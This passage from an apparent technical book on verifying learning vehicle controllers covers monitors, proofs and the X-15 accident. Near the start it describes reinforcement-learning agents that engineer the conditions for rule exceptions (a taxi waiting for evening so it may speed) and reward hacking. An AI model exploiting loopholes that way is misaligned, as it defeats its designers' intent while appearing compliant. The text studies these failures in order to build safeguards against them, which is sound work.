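### A taxi that waits for evening

In another version of the grid, the taxi lost no points for waiting without a passenger. The speed limit did not apply to a taxi that was running late, defined as any taxi carrying a passenger in the evening. The trained taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger, then drove fast. It earned the highest possible reward and committed no violations.

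Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent creates the conditions for an exception to a rule and then takes advantage of it. He also describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. If carrying more passengers earns a higher reward, the tram can wait at a stop until it is late, fill up and then speed.

Formal verification would not catch this by itself. A model checker could correctly prove that the tram never exceeds the limit unless it is late, but the specification leaves out the purpose of the exception, which is to help a tram recover from delays it did not cause.

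Alcaraz's remedy is to record whether the agent's own choices made the exception more likely. The agent first avoids violations, then avoids using exceptions that it caused itself, and only then considers the reward. In six small test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, an agent with this remedy in four, and an agent with a more elaborate version in all six. The more elaborate version lets the agent use an exception that it triggered while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, if a household shares energy with its neighbours and thereby becomes entitled to buy more, it may use that entitlement.

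There were only six cases, and Alcaraz himself decided what counted as correct in each. He writes that no existing method rules out norm avoidance. His own method does not cover agents that trigger exceptions for one another. For example, two trams could hold each other up, and each might pass the test of not having caused its own delay even though together they caused both delays.

### Why a high ethical score does not show compliance

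Developers might hope to show that a component behaves ethically by pointing to its high score on an ethical reward. One problem is that a total can hide a violation. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, give each norm a number φ, which is negative if an action breaks the norm, and a weight α. They define two measures:

conscience score = sum of α × φ over all norms

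deviation = sum of α × max(0, −φ) over all norms

Suppose a car can either overtake a cyclist too closely or wait behind. Overtaking gets −1 for keeping a safe distance and +5 for punctuality, while waiting gets +1 for each. With equal weights of 1, overtaking has a conscience score of 4 and waiting has a score of 2, so endangering the cyclist looks more ethical. The deviation is 1 for overtaking and 0 for waiting. If all weights are positive, the deviation is zero only when the car satisfies every norm.

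Measuring violations separately is better, but it would not have exposed the taxi that waited for evening, because that taxi committed none. The deeper problem is that a reward is only a stand-in for what its designers want. Training favours whatever behaviour raises the reward, including by exploiting mistakes in it, which researchers call reward hacking. A component trained on an ethical reward will therefore tend to score well on it whether or not it behaves ethically, so the score is weak evidence that it does. In the study by Mbrice and colleagues, the learned reward held steady while the results it was supposed to represent got worse.

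A requirement not used in training is a better test, because the network could not have learned to exploit it. The casualty rule was such a test for the network trained on human feedback. Even on such a test, a high average would not be a proof.

### Norms that engineers can read

If the component learns the norms in a readable form, people can inspect them before anyone relies on them. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) tries this with cars at a pedestrian crossing. Each of the 384 situations combines the car's position, the colour of the light, the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the type of vehicle and whether an emergency vehicle is present. In each situation, a car can stay or move forward. The model learns a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible each move is, and flags moves below 0.5 as violations.

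The model learned from 300 simulated drivers who obeyed a norm it was never shown. They entered the crossing only when the light was green, no emergency vehicle was present and no pedestrian was within three metres, and they never stopped on it. They also never met a nearby pedestrian while the light was green, so the model could not learn from their driving what to do then. Sulc added a written rule that a car must never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it, and required that at least one move always be permitted. He tested several models on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm.

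| What the model uses | Violations flagged, pedestrian on the crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Law-abiding drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the moves seen, with all others forbidden | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Training on the drivers alone | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| The same, with the rule added afterwards | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Training on the drivers, the rule and the requirement | 100% | 29% | 20% |

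The model trained on the drivers alone had learned that green means go, and would have let a car drive at someone on the crossing. Adding the rule afterwards fixed this but left three situations with no permitted move, so the model flagged drivers who were waiting. Training with the rule and the requirement removed these dead ends. It also made the model more cautious about pedestrians close to the crossing, whom the rule does not mention. But the model still missed 71% of the violations involving those pedestrians on average, and the result varied widely between runs.

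Sulc also found that training a model to follow a rule does not guarantee that it will. When he only rewarded the model for always leaving some move permitted, three of five runs again permitted cars to enter the crossing with a pedestrian on it. So he built the rule into the model as a mask, which sets the permission for those moves to zero whatever the training produces. Engineers use similar filters to keep learning components safe in service.

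The mask makes it easy to prove that the model follows the written rule. The learned permissions have no such guarantee, but engineers can read them. There are 432 of them, one for each of the two moves in the 216 situations covered in training. Someone who read them all would see that the permission to enter on green with a pedestrian one metre away is about 0.5, and could object before anyone used the model to judge drivers. People can also discuss entry by entry whether the policy is right, which they cannot do with the 44,000 parameters of the collision network.

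A high number in the table may mean that a move is acceptable or that nothing in the data or the rules applied to it, because an entry that training never tested keeps its starting value. Sulc also warns that a wrong or incomplete rule produces a wrong table with no sign of the error. Ten more yes-or-no features, such as rain or a school nearby, would turn 384 situations into almost 400,000. That is too many for a person to read, though a program could still check them all against written rules.

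Like the hand-written agents, the model depends on accurate inputs, and it will look up the wrong entry if a camera misjudges a pedestrian's distance. Retraining the model on new drivers is easier to handle, because engineers can list every permission that has changed and decide whether to accept each change before the new version enters service.

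## What happens to a proof when the component goes on learning?

Unlike retraining Sulc's crossing model, retraining a neural network does not produce a readable list of changes, because each parameter affects many decisions. A proof about a network applies to one set of parameters, so it does not cover the network that further learning produces.

A controller with a single learned parameter, w, shows the problem. It multiplies its input x, which lies between −10 and 10, by w:

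output = w × x

The output must stay between −5 and 5. Since x can be as large as 10, the largest output is ten times w.

| w | Largest output | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | No |

Suppose engineers prove the controller safe at w = 0.4 and let it go on learning in service. It is still safe if learning moves w to 0.49, but not if w reaches 0.55. Even then, the output breaks the limit only when x is above about 9.1 or below about −9.1, so the vehicle could run for months before anyone noticed the fault.

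Engineers can prove the property again after every change, or keep the old proof as long as the change stays within its margin, which lets w rise from 0.4 by up to 0.1. They can also restrict what the controller can learn. If the program keeps w between −0.5 and 0.5, resetting it to the nearer limit whenever training pushes it outside that range, one short proof covers everything the controller will ever learn.

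### Proving the property again

Verification tools normally start from scratch on each new version of a network, however small the change. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from the record of the old proof instead. Tools spend much of their time on attempts that fail and force them to split the problem into further cases. In the paper's small example, the tool computed bounds nine times for the original network. Four attempts failed, and the other five settled the final cases. For the updated network, the tool went straight to those five, and it needed only three computations after dropping the splits that helped least. The tool still checks every case on the new network, so an unhelpful record slows the tool down but cannot produce a false proof.

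On average, this made verification 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But most of the updates were mild, because Ugare and colleagues had only rounded the parameters to make the networks smaller or faster. When they changed every parameter at random by 2%, which they consider a bigger change than ordinary retraining causes, the method was still 1.3 to 2 times faster. When they raised the change to 10%, it ran at 0.57 to 1.05 times the speed of a fresh proof, so reusing the old record mostly slowed verification down.

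Verifying each new version also involves many separate questions, and tools can share work between them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a tool that records which combinations of neuron states it has already ruled out, and reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. But Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that reusing intermediate results can even slow verification down. Their method, which first estimates whether reuse is worthwhile, was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier method.

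Gains of this size are useful to a company that retrains its object detector in the office every month. They matter much less for a controller that adjusts itself many times a second, because the vehicle would have to run the verification tool itself and finish each proof before the adjustment took effect. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, 2024) calls for learning systems that work out how far their own changes have weakened the original verification and warn their users. A more ambitious system might repeat the verification itself, but then somebody would have to verify the program that does this.

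### Keeping the old proof

A proof often shows more than it needs to, so its conclusion can still hold after a small change to the component. Suppose a proof about a two-layer network established that the first layer never outputs more than 4, and that the second layer turns anything up to 4 into at most 5. After retraining, engineers only have to check that both statements are still true. They can check them separately and at the same time, and each check is much easier than verifying the whole network at once.

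Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that steered around a track by camera. They retrained its network four times in small steps. The ranges from the original proof remained valid each time, and checking them took between 4% and 38% of the time of that proof. These figures assume that the separate checks all run in parallel, so they count only the slowest one. If a layer's outputs no longer fit their range, engineers can compute a wider range and check whether the outputs of a later layer still fit theirs. In the worst case, they have to redo the whole proof.

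The proof covered only the last part of the network, because the tools could not handle all of it. Cheng and Yan also kept the earlier layers, which process the image, fixed during retraining. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about a detector that is still learning what a pedestrian looks like.

Sometimes engineers can limit the effect of an update from its size alone. In the one-parameter controller, x is never beyond 10, so changing w by 0.1 changes the output by at most 1. Engineers can do a similar calculation for many networks, though the limit it gives may be far larger than any change in output that actually occurs. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) adds a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared size, which outsiders can check without seeing the parameters. For GPT-2, an early language model, the proof took up 1.7 megabytes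 and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. A railway could use this to hold a supplier to an agreed limit on updates. But the method limits only how much the parameters change, not how the model behaves. An increase of 0.1 keeps the output within its limit if w starts at 0.4, but breaks that limit if w starts at 0.45.

### Learning inside a proved-safe set

In a network, every parameter is given a range, just as w was kept between −0.5 and 0.5. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest set of ranges around the trained parameters within which the network always meets a requirement. They use interval bound propagation, but with ranges for the parameters instead of the inputs. During later training, the program moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the edge. The guarantee then holds whatever new data and training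 method the engineers use.

Their experiments, on images and text, required a minimum average accuracy on the old task. They estimated this accuracy from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical. An average is also a weak requirement for a component that affects people's safety. A detector with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could miss every wheelchair user if they made up less than 5% of the examples. The bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, which can shrink the permitted ranges in the early layers until those layers hardly learn.

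*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to learning by trial and error, and its requirement must hold in every listed case, not just on average. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake, represented as a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. The researchers list every square next to a hole and the safe moves from it. They then compute ranges within which the network always picks a safe move on those squares. They train the agent on a second lake with the holes in different places, then test it again on the first.

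| How the agent trained on the new lake | Squares next to old holes with a safe move | Safe journeys on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without restrictions | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Inside the proved-safe ranges | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that chose correctly on 88% of the dangerous squares still fell in on most journeys, because one wrong move on its route was enough. The penalty, a standard way to stop networks forgetting, helped but gave no guarantee.

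The guarantee covers only the old lake. The agent could fall into every hole in the new one without leaving its permitted ranges. The ranges may also exclude the behaviour that the new task requires, and on a larger, eight-by-eight lake the restricted agent did slightly worse at it. The method requires a finite list of situations, which a camera image does not provide.

This approach would suit the classifier in the burning train better, provided that the classifier used only a few sensor readings with a limited number of values. Engineers could list every situation with a fire alarm in a tunnel and compute parameter ranges within which the classifier never treats any of them as normal operation. Within those ranges, the classifier could learn about smoking brakes on open bridges and still handle the tunnel situations safely, but there would be no guarantee that what it learned about the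 brakes was correct.

### The X-15

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of self-adjusting controllers long before they used neural networks. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. It responded very differently to its controls in the thin air near space and the dense air lower down. One of the three aircraft therefore had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains, the numbers like w that set how strongly a controller reacts to an error.

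*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how the MH-96 controller measured oscillations at about half a cycle per second, where instability would first appear. If the oscillations became too large, the controller lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain to keep the response as strong as possible. Pilots generally rated the X-15 with the MH-96 at least as highly as the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains.

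On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment slightly degraded the X-15's controls during the climb, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The aircraft drifted off its heading, climbed to 266,000 feet (81 km) and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was diving upside down. The MH-96 adaptive control system then began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The accident had several causes, and NASA's account says that the control system "contributed". *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

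The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a sensible rule, but the rule came without a proof that the aircraft would remain stable. Control theorists later found learning rules that do have one. The proof concerns the rule itself and not any particular value of w, so it remains valid as w changes. In a simplified case, e is the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended motion, d is the difference between w and its unknown ideal value, and x is a measured signal:

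de/dt = −e + d × x

dw/dt = −e × x

The top line describes the aircraft and the bottom line is the learning rule. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, like the height of the marble in the bowl, that combines both differences:

V = (e² + d²) / 2

As long as the ideal value stays the same, d changes at the same rate as w, so:

dV/dt = e × (−e + d × x) + d × (−e × x) = −e²

The terms with d cancel, and −e² is never positive, so V never rises. Neither e nor d can therefore exceed a limit set by their starting values. If the aircraft is damaged, the ideal value may jump, which raises both V and the limit. The proof also depends on the top line describing the aircraft accurately.

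Dydek and colleagues designed a more elaborate controller of this type for a simulated X-15. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft spun and crashed with a reconstruction of the MH-96, but recovered and completed the flight with the new controller. They conclude that modern controllers would have made all the X-15's flights safe, which is more than a simulation of one failure can establish. The simulation also differs in places from the real accident, as Adams got out of the spin and the simulated aircraft with the reconstructed MH-96 never did.

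### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006, NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight aboard a heavily modified F-15 fighter. They were meant to help a pilot land a damaged aircraft. Engineers simulated damage, for example by locking part of the tail in one position, and the networks learned to correct for the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual responses.

The project's accounts of the proof are hard to reconcile. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees limits on the tracking error and the networks' parameters. But in their slides *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, two of the same engineers report that an attempt to prove stability by Lyapunov methods "was not conclusive". Burken and Larson (2009) do not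 explain the difference. The guarantee probably applies to the equations of the learning rule, while the project had to verify a real aircraft. The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers had to assume that it could fail at any time and send an extreme command.

A guaranteed limit may also be too high to be useful. In one simulator test with no damage to correct, four parameters that affected side-to-side turning kept growing throughout. They stayed small, but the test did not show where they would have stopped.

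The team therefore verified the aircraft by limiting what the networks could do to it. In a simulated failure, the network kept commanding the nose up. A basic safety limit disconnected the network at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. A new limiter restricted how far and how fast the commands could drift in one direction, which kept the peak to about 2.3 g. When a command reached the limit, the limiter also stopped the network's learning. If the command stayed there too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller, which happened 14 times.

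Larson and colleagues use "formal verification" to mean scripted tests with written pass-or-fail criteria. They tested the networks and the limiter thoroughly this way, but did not prove that either would work in every case.

### Assume-guarantee proof

A learning component also interacts with other components, some of which may be learning too. To verify a whole railway at once, a tool would have to search every combination of the trains' states. Engineers can instead use assume-guarantee proof, verifying each part separately under stated assumptions about the others and then checking that the others satisfy those assumptions.

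Suppose two driverless cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The rear car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Engineers have proved two statements:

- The front car never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared.
- If the front car never brakes harder than that, the rear car never hits it.

Together, these prove that the cars do not collide. The front car stops in 75 metres. The rear car needs 90 metres, because it covers 15 metres before braking, and it stops 5 metres behind the front car.

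Suppose the front car goes on learning and finds that braking at 9 metres per second squared lets it stop in 50 metres. The rear car still needs 90 metres to stop but has only 70, so it crashes. The proof about the rear car is still correct, because it covers only cases where the front car brakes gently enough. The front car has become better at avoiding obstacles, and each car would still meet its own safety requirement if tested alone.

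Engineers could restrict the front car's learning so that it never brakes harder than 6. This would restore the combined proof, but the car would then hit a person 60 metres ahead whom it could otherwise have avoided. They could instead make the rear car keep more than 40 metres back, and prove its behaviour again under the new assumption. Whenever one part changes, somebody has to check every assumption about it in the proofs for the other parts.

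A proof needs extra care when two parts rely on each other. If each of two cars is required only to keep to its lane while the other does, both satisfy that rule even when both have left their lanes. A sound proof must also show that both start in their lanes and that neither can be the first to leave.

### Do verified holons make a verified whole?

Pazzi (2013), in *Systems of Systems Modeled by a Hierarchical Part-Whole State-Based Formalism*, argues that engineers who have verified a holon can build it into larger systems without reconsidering its internal safety. His method makes this possible by restricting communication: a whole commands its parts, and the parts only report back to it, never communicating directly with one another. For example, an overheating engine reports to its aircraft, which reduces the engine's power and reports to air traffic control. Air traffic control then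 orders another aircraft to abort its landing and free the runway.

His worked example is a crossroads where a farm road meets a main road. One controller commands both traffic lights. Starting from the opening position, engineers can calculate which combination of lights each command produces:

| State of the crossroads | Main road | Farm road |
|---|---|---|
| Main road open | Green | Red |
| Changing over | Yellow | Red |
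| Farm road open | Red | Green |
| Changing back | Red | Yellow |

There are no other combinations, so both lights are never green together. A town's traffic system can then include the crossroads as a single part with four states.

The argument works because the lights respond to each command in a fixed way. If the farm-road light learned to turn green early whenever its sensor detected an empty main road, the controller's commands would no longer determine the light's colour. The table would be wrong, and so would any proof about the town that relied on it.

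Pazzi's claim is also limited to internal safety. Suppose a railway crosses the farm road just behind the light, and cars queue back across the track when the light is red. A train could hit a car even if the crossroads and the level crossing each satisfied their own specifications. This is emergent behaviour, and it requires no learning. Pazzi's method could prevent it by placing both under a larger whole with a rule against queues on the track, but only if somebody thought of that rule.

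Components that do different jobs are harder still to combine. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The vehicle has to perceive the pedestrian in sensor signals, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Engineers describe these steps in different terms, and a proof about one does not translate easily into a proof about the next.

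### Acceptable parts, unacceptable whole

Ethical requirements can fail in the same way, as Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledged. In their tunnel fire scenario, stopping at the tunnel's end saved one more passenger than stopping 300 metres beyond it. Suppose a train's controller at first prefers the farther stop and later learns to prefer the nearer one, which is an improvement under its own policy.

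But suppose a second train is following through the same tunnel. Engineers had proved that it could always get out, assuming that a burning train would leave the exit clear. Instead, it has to stop in the tunnel behind the fire, and its passengers are trapped in smoke even though both controllers are following their policies. A policy that counted everyone in the tunnel would avoid this, but the first train would need to know where the second one was and how many people were aboard, and a proof would have to cover both trains together.

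Harm can also build up from decisions that are each acceptable. Suppose an ethical policy lets a car impose an injury risk of up to one in ten million each time it passes a cyclist. If 100,000 cars pass the same cyclist in a year, the cyclist's yearly risk could reach about 1%, even if engineers have proved that every car follows the policy. To keep the yearly risk below one in 10,000, they would have to tighten the limit to one in a billion per pass and assume that traffic did not increase. If the cars' navigation systems then learned that the cyclist's street was ten seconds quicker and sent three times as many cars down it, the risk could triple, even though each car passed as carefully as before.

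## Can a verified monitor make an unverified learner safe?

Engineers can pair a learning component with a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks each action the component proposes. If the monitor rejects an action, the vehicle carries out a fallback instead, such as braking to a stop. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the fallback. Because these stay the same while the component learns, engineers do not have to repeat the proof each time it learns something. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because complete verification of realistic learning systems is still not feasible.

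The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. According to *GURU* (2026), they have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. Railway signalling has a similar design called the safety bag, in which a separate program with its own safety rules checks the main program's commands and blocks any that break a rule. The Austrian signalling system Elektra was built this way.

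The design suits learning components because the safety case rests on the monitor, so engineers can retrain or replace the learner without redoing the safety case. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when this separation between safety case and learner holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. The separation fails, for example, if the monitor depends on information from the component it checks. If the driving program and the monitor both use the same object detector to determine whether the track is clear, retraining the detector also changes what the monitor allows.

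### A stopping rule

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act and another 33 while braking, so it needs 43 metres to stop. For speed v, reaction time t and braking b:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

The monitor allows an action only if, at the next check, the car's stopping distance will still be no more than its distance to the nearest obstacle. Otherwise the car brakes. If the car can stop in time at the start, every permitted action keeps this true, and so does braking. The car therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the learner proposes. This proof doesn't depend on the learner's size, so it holds for a driving model with 10 billion parameters as well as for a network with two neurons.

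The guarantee depends on the car detecting obstacles at 43 metres and braking at the 6 metres per second squared used in the rule. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 77 metres to stop. If the monitor still used 6, it would start braking 43 metres away and the car would hit the obstacle at about 51 km/h. On a dry road, if the sensors first detected the obstacle at 35 metres, the car would hit it at 36 km/h.

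Engineers can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles at 60 metres, the car can travel at up to 86 km/h on the dry road but only 63 km/h on the wet one. The difficulty is in showing that the sensors are that reliable. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, says that proved monitors can eliminate safety-relevant control errors, but only if sensor errors stay within known bounds. He calls finding well-supported bounds the true challenge.

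A stopping monitor needs less from its sensors than the driving program. It has to detect that something is 43 metres ahead, but not identify it as a person or a bush, so engineers could give it a radar instead of a learned detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, explains that a second copy of the learned detector would not be enough because copies can share a design fault, whereas different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail together. But a monitor that cannot tell a person from a plastic bag has to brake for both, and emergency braking on a train can injure standing passengers.

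### Monitors derived from proofs

Real vehicles need more complicated rules, and a condition is easy to leave out. André Platzer's research group derives the rule from the proof. The researchers write a model that combines the controller's possible choices with equations for the vehicle's motion, then use the program KeYmaera X to prove that no permitted choice leads to an accident. The proof cannot succeed until they have found every condition that safety requires in the model. A method called ModelPlex turns these conditions into a formula for the monitor to check. Another tool, VeriPhy, produces machine code with a proof that the code preserves the guarantee.

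Platzer's group used an earlier version of KeYmaera to verify safety properties of the protocol for the European Train Control System, as *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) reports. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a simpler train to show how a monitor works. The train must not pass point e, the end of the track that the control centre has cleared for it. It may accelerate only if:

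x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking and T the longest time between two checks. The train may accelerate only if it could do so until the next check and still stop before e. At 30 metres per second, with acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, braking of 1 metre per second squared and one second between checks, it needs 495 metres of clear track to be allowed to accelerate. With less, it must brake, and stopping takes 450 metres.

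A train brakes less effectively downhill, so Feng and colleagues designed a monitor that starts by assuming the steepest possible slope and relaxes that assumption as it measures the real one. The monitor learns in service, but the proof already covers this because better measurements can only narrow its estimates. Measurements contain random errors, so the guarantee is probabilistic. For trains on varied tracks, the researchers limited the chance of a wrong estimate causing an accident to one in ten million per run. Over a million runs, that risk could reach about 10%, so a railway would probably want a stricter limit.

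In simulation, trains that learned without a monitor had on average between 94 and 111 accidents during training, depending on the task, while trains with a monitor had none. On one set of tracks, the average score for fast journeys was 10.0 without a monitor, 9.1 with the adaptive monitor, and 5.8 with a monitor that always assumed the worst slope. In a similar experiment, aircraft learning to avoid each other had 987 accidents during training without a monitor and none with one.

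Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did the same for a car following another in a single lane. Their rule assumes that the front car may brake as hard as any car can, and that the rear car can count only on its own guaranteed minimum braking. The proof covers a journey of any length, unlike the five-second proofs in the 2026 verification competition. Without a monitor, a network trained in a motorway simulator crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the front car braked hard, because cars in its training had rarely done so. It never crashed with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, or with a shield, a monitor that lets the network take its next-best action that the rule permits.

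The researchers then trained a better network, which had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. A verification tool still found starting positions from which over 4,800 simulated runs ended in a crash. Engineers who relied on the test runs might have decided that this network did not need a monitor.

Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator's "brake" command could make a car speed up. In the default setting, the command lowered the car's target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. A monitor that used this command as its fallback could drive the car into the obstacle it had just detected. The proof assumes that braking slows the car, so someone has to check that the real command does.

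Monitors can help check such assumptions. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved properties of a simple model of a car following a path, then compared the model with Autoware, an open-source driving program. In simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, Autoware reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. That speed error would add about 3 metres to the 43-metre stopping distance, so engineers would need to allow for it. The monitor examined recordings and could not intervene, and the study did not include a real car.

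### Ships that follow the collision rules

A shield can enforce traffic rules as well as distances. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translated the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea into temporal logic and ranked them. A last-minute emergency manoeuvre comes first, then the duties to give way, then the duty to keep course and speed when the other ship must give way. At each step, a program works out which actions comply, and the learner can choose only from those.

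They trained a simulated container ship on encounters with one other ship and tested it on 600 new ones. The rules appeared in every ship's reward, but only some had the shield:

| When the shield was active | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.7% | 2.85% |
| Only after training | 47.6% | 0% |
| During and after training | 86.3% | 0% |

The ships with a shield never broke a rule. But a ship that had trained without one reached its goal only about half as often once the researchers added one, probably because the shield led the ship into situations it had rarely met in training. The effect was much smaller in 49 encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast, which were less critical. An engineer who adds a monitor to a finished component may therefore get a safe vehicle that often fails at its task.

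The proof covers only compliance with the formalised rules, while the absence of collisions was observed in simulations. The method assumes exact knowledge of the other ship's position and speed, and it handles only two ships. With three, the rules can require a ship to hold its course for one and turn away for another, without specifying how to resolve the conflict. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can formally verify such cases until regulators provide the missing guidance.

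### Checking a car's path on the road

Many vehicles can move in many ways on a road, so some monitors recalculate the danger during the drive. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an early version in drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The monitor computes every place other road users could reach and checks that the car's planned path avoids those places.

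If the monitor rejected every path that was not safe to the end, the car would hardly move in dense traffic. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only the start of each path:

1. The driving program plans a path based on what other road users will probably do.
2. The monitor computes everything they could legally do and finds the last point on the path from which the car could still escape.
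3. It adds a fail-safe path from that point to a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If it finds one, the car may start the new path. Otherwise the car keeps to the last approved path, including its fail-safe ending.

Online verification has been tested on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands in place of a sensible driving program. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe paths, even when its driving program took no account of other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) used such checks on a large language model's driving decisions. It checks the model's suggestions in order until one passes, and keeps a fail-safe path ready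 in case none does.

The calculation covers the legal behaviour of other road users, with some allowance for those who have already broken the rules. Pek and colleagues call the result "legal safety": the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into its field of view, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector mistakes for a bush.

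### Avoiding blame and avoiding collisions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of driving rules, gives a guarantee of the same type. Its rule for following another car assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the rear car reacts in half a second, one plausible set of values gives:

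| | Assumption | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car | Speeds up at 2 m/s², then brakes at 6 m/s² | 47 m |
| Front car | Brakes at 9 m/s² at most | 22 m |
| Required gap | | 25 m |

With a gap of 25 metres, the rear car does not hit the front car as long as the assumptions hold. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the rear car runs into it at about 58 km/h, even though it kept the required distance. The rules establish that a car following them does not cause a collision if the stated assumptions about others hold, but it can still be in one.

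*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies a model of these rules and derives specific controllers from it that the proof also covers. Pek and Althoff argue that the rules cannot give strong guarantees because they rely on other road users following common sense, and that the rules lack a formal specification for checking a car's path as it drives. Their own method has a better specification, but it also relies on most people obeying the law. They list as an advantage that the maker can show, after a collision, that somebody else broke the rules.

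This advantage points to an ethical objection, which is that a person can be blameless and still have behaved badly. Suppose a car is driving at the legal limit of 50 km/h past a row of parked vans near a school. The law expects children to wait at the kerb. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead, the car hits the child at 45 km/h, given the reaction time and dry-road braking from the stopping rule. The child made the mistake, but a decent driver would have expected children to make mistakes and slowed down. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also permits a car to help cause an accident between two others.

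Defenders can reply that no car can guarantee to avoid every collision. Somebody can drive into a parked car, and a car in a traffic jam has nowhere to go. A rule that forbade all collisions would keep every car off the road, so a proof has to assume something about other people. Avoiding blame can then be the minimum requirement, and engineers can require more by changing the assumptions. If the monitor assumes that a child may appear 10 metres ahead, the same stopping formula limits the car to 30 km/h. Krasowski and Althoff's ships had an emergency rule for when other ships did not give way, which shows that a specification can protect people from their own mistakes.

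The reply is a convincing defence of using such rules, but proving blamelessness does not prove ethical behaviour. The same formula allows 50 km/h or 30 km/h depending on its assumptions about children, and those assumptions determine how much risk a child faces for making a mistake.

### When no fallback is acceptable

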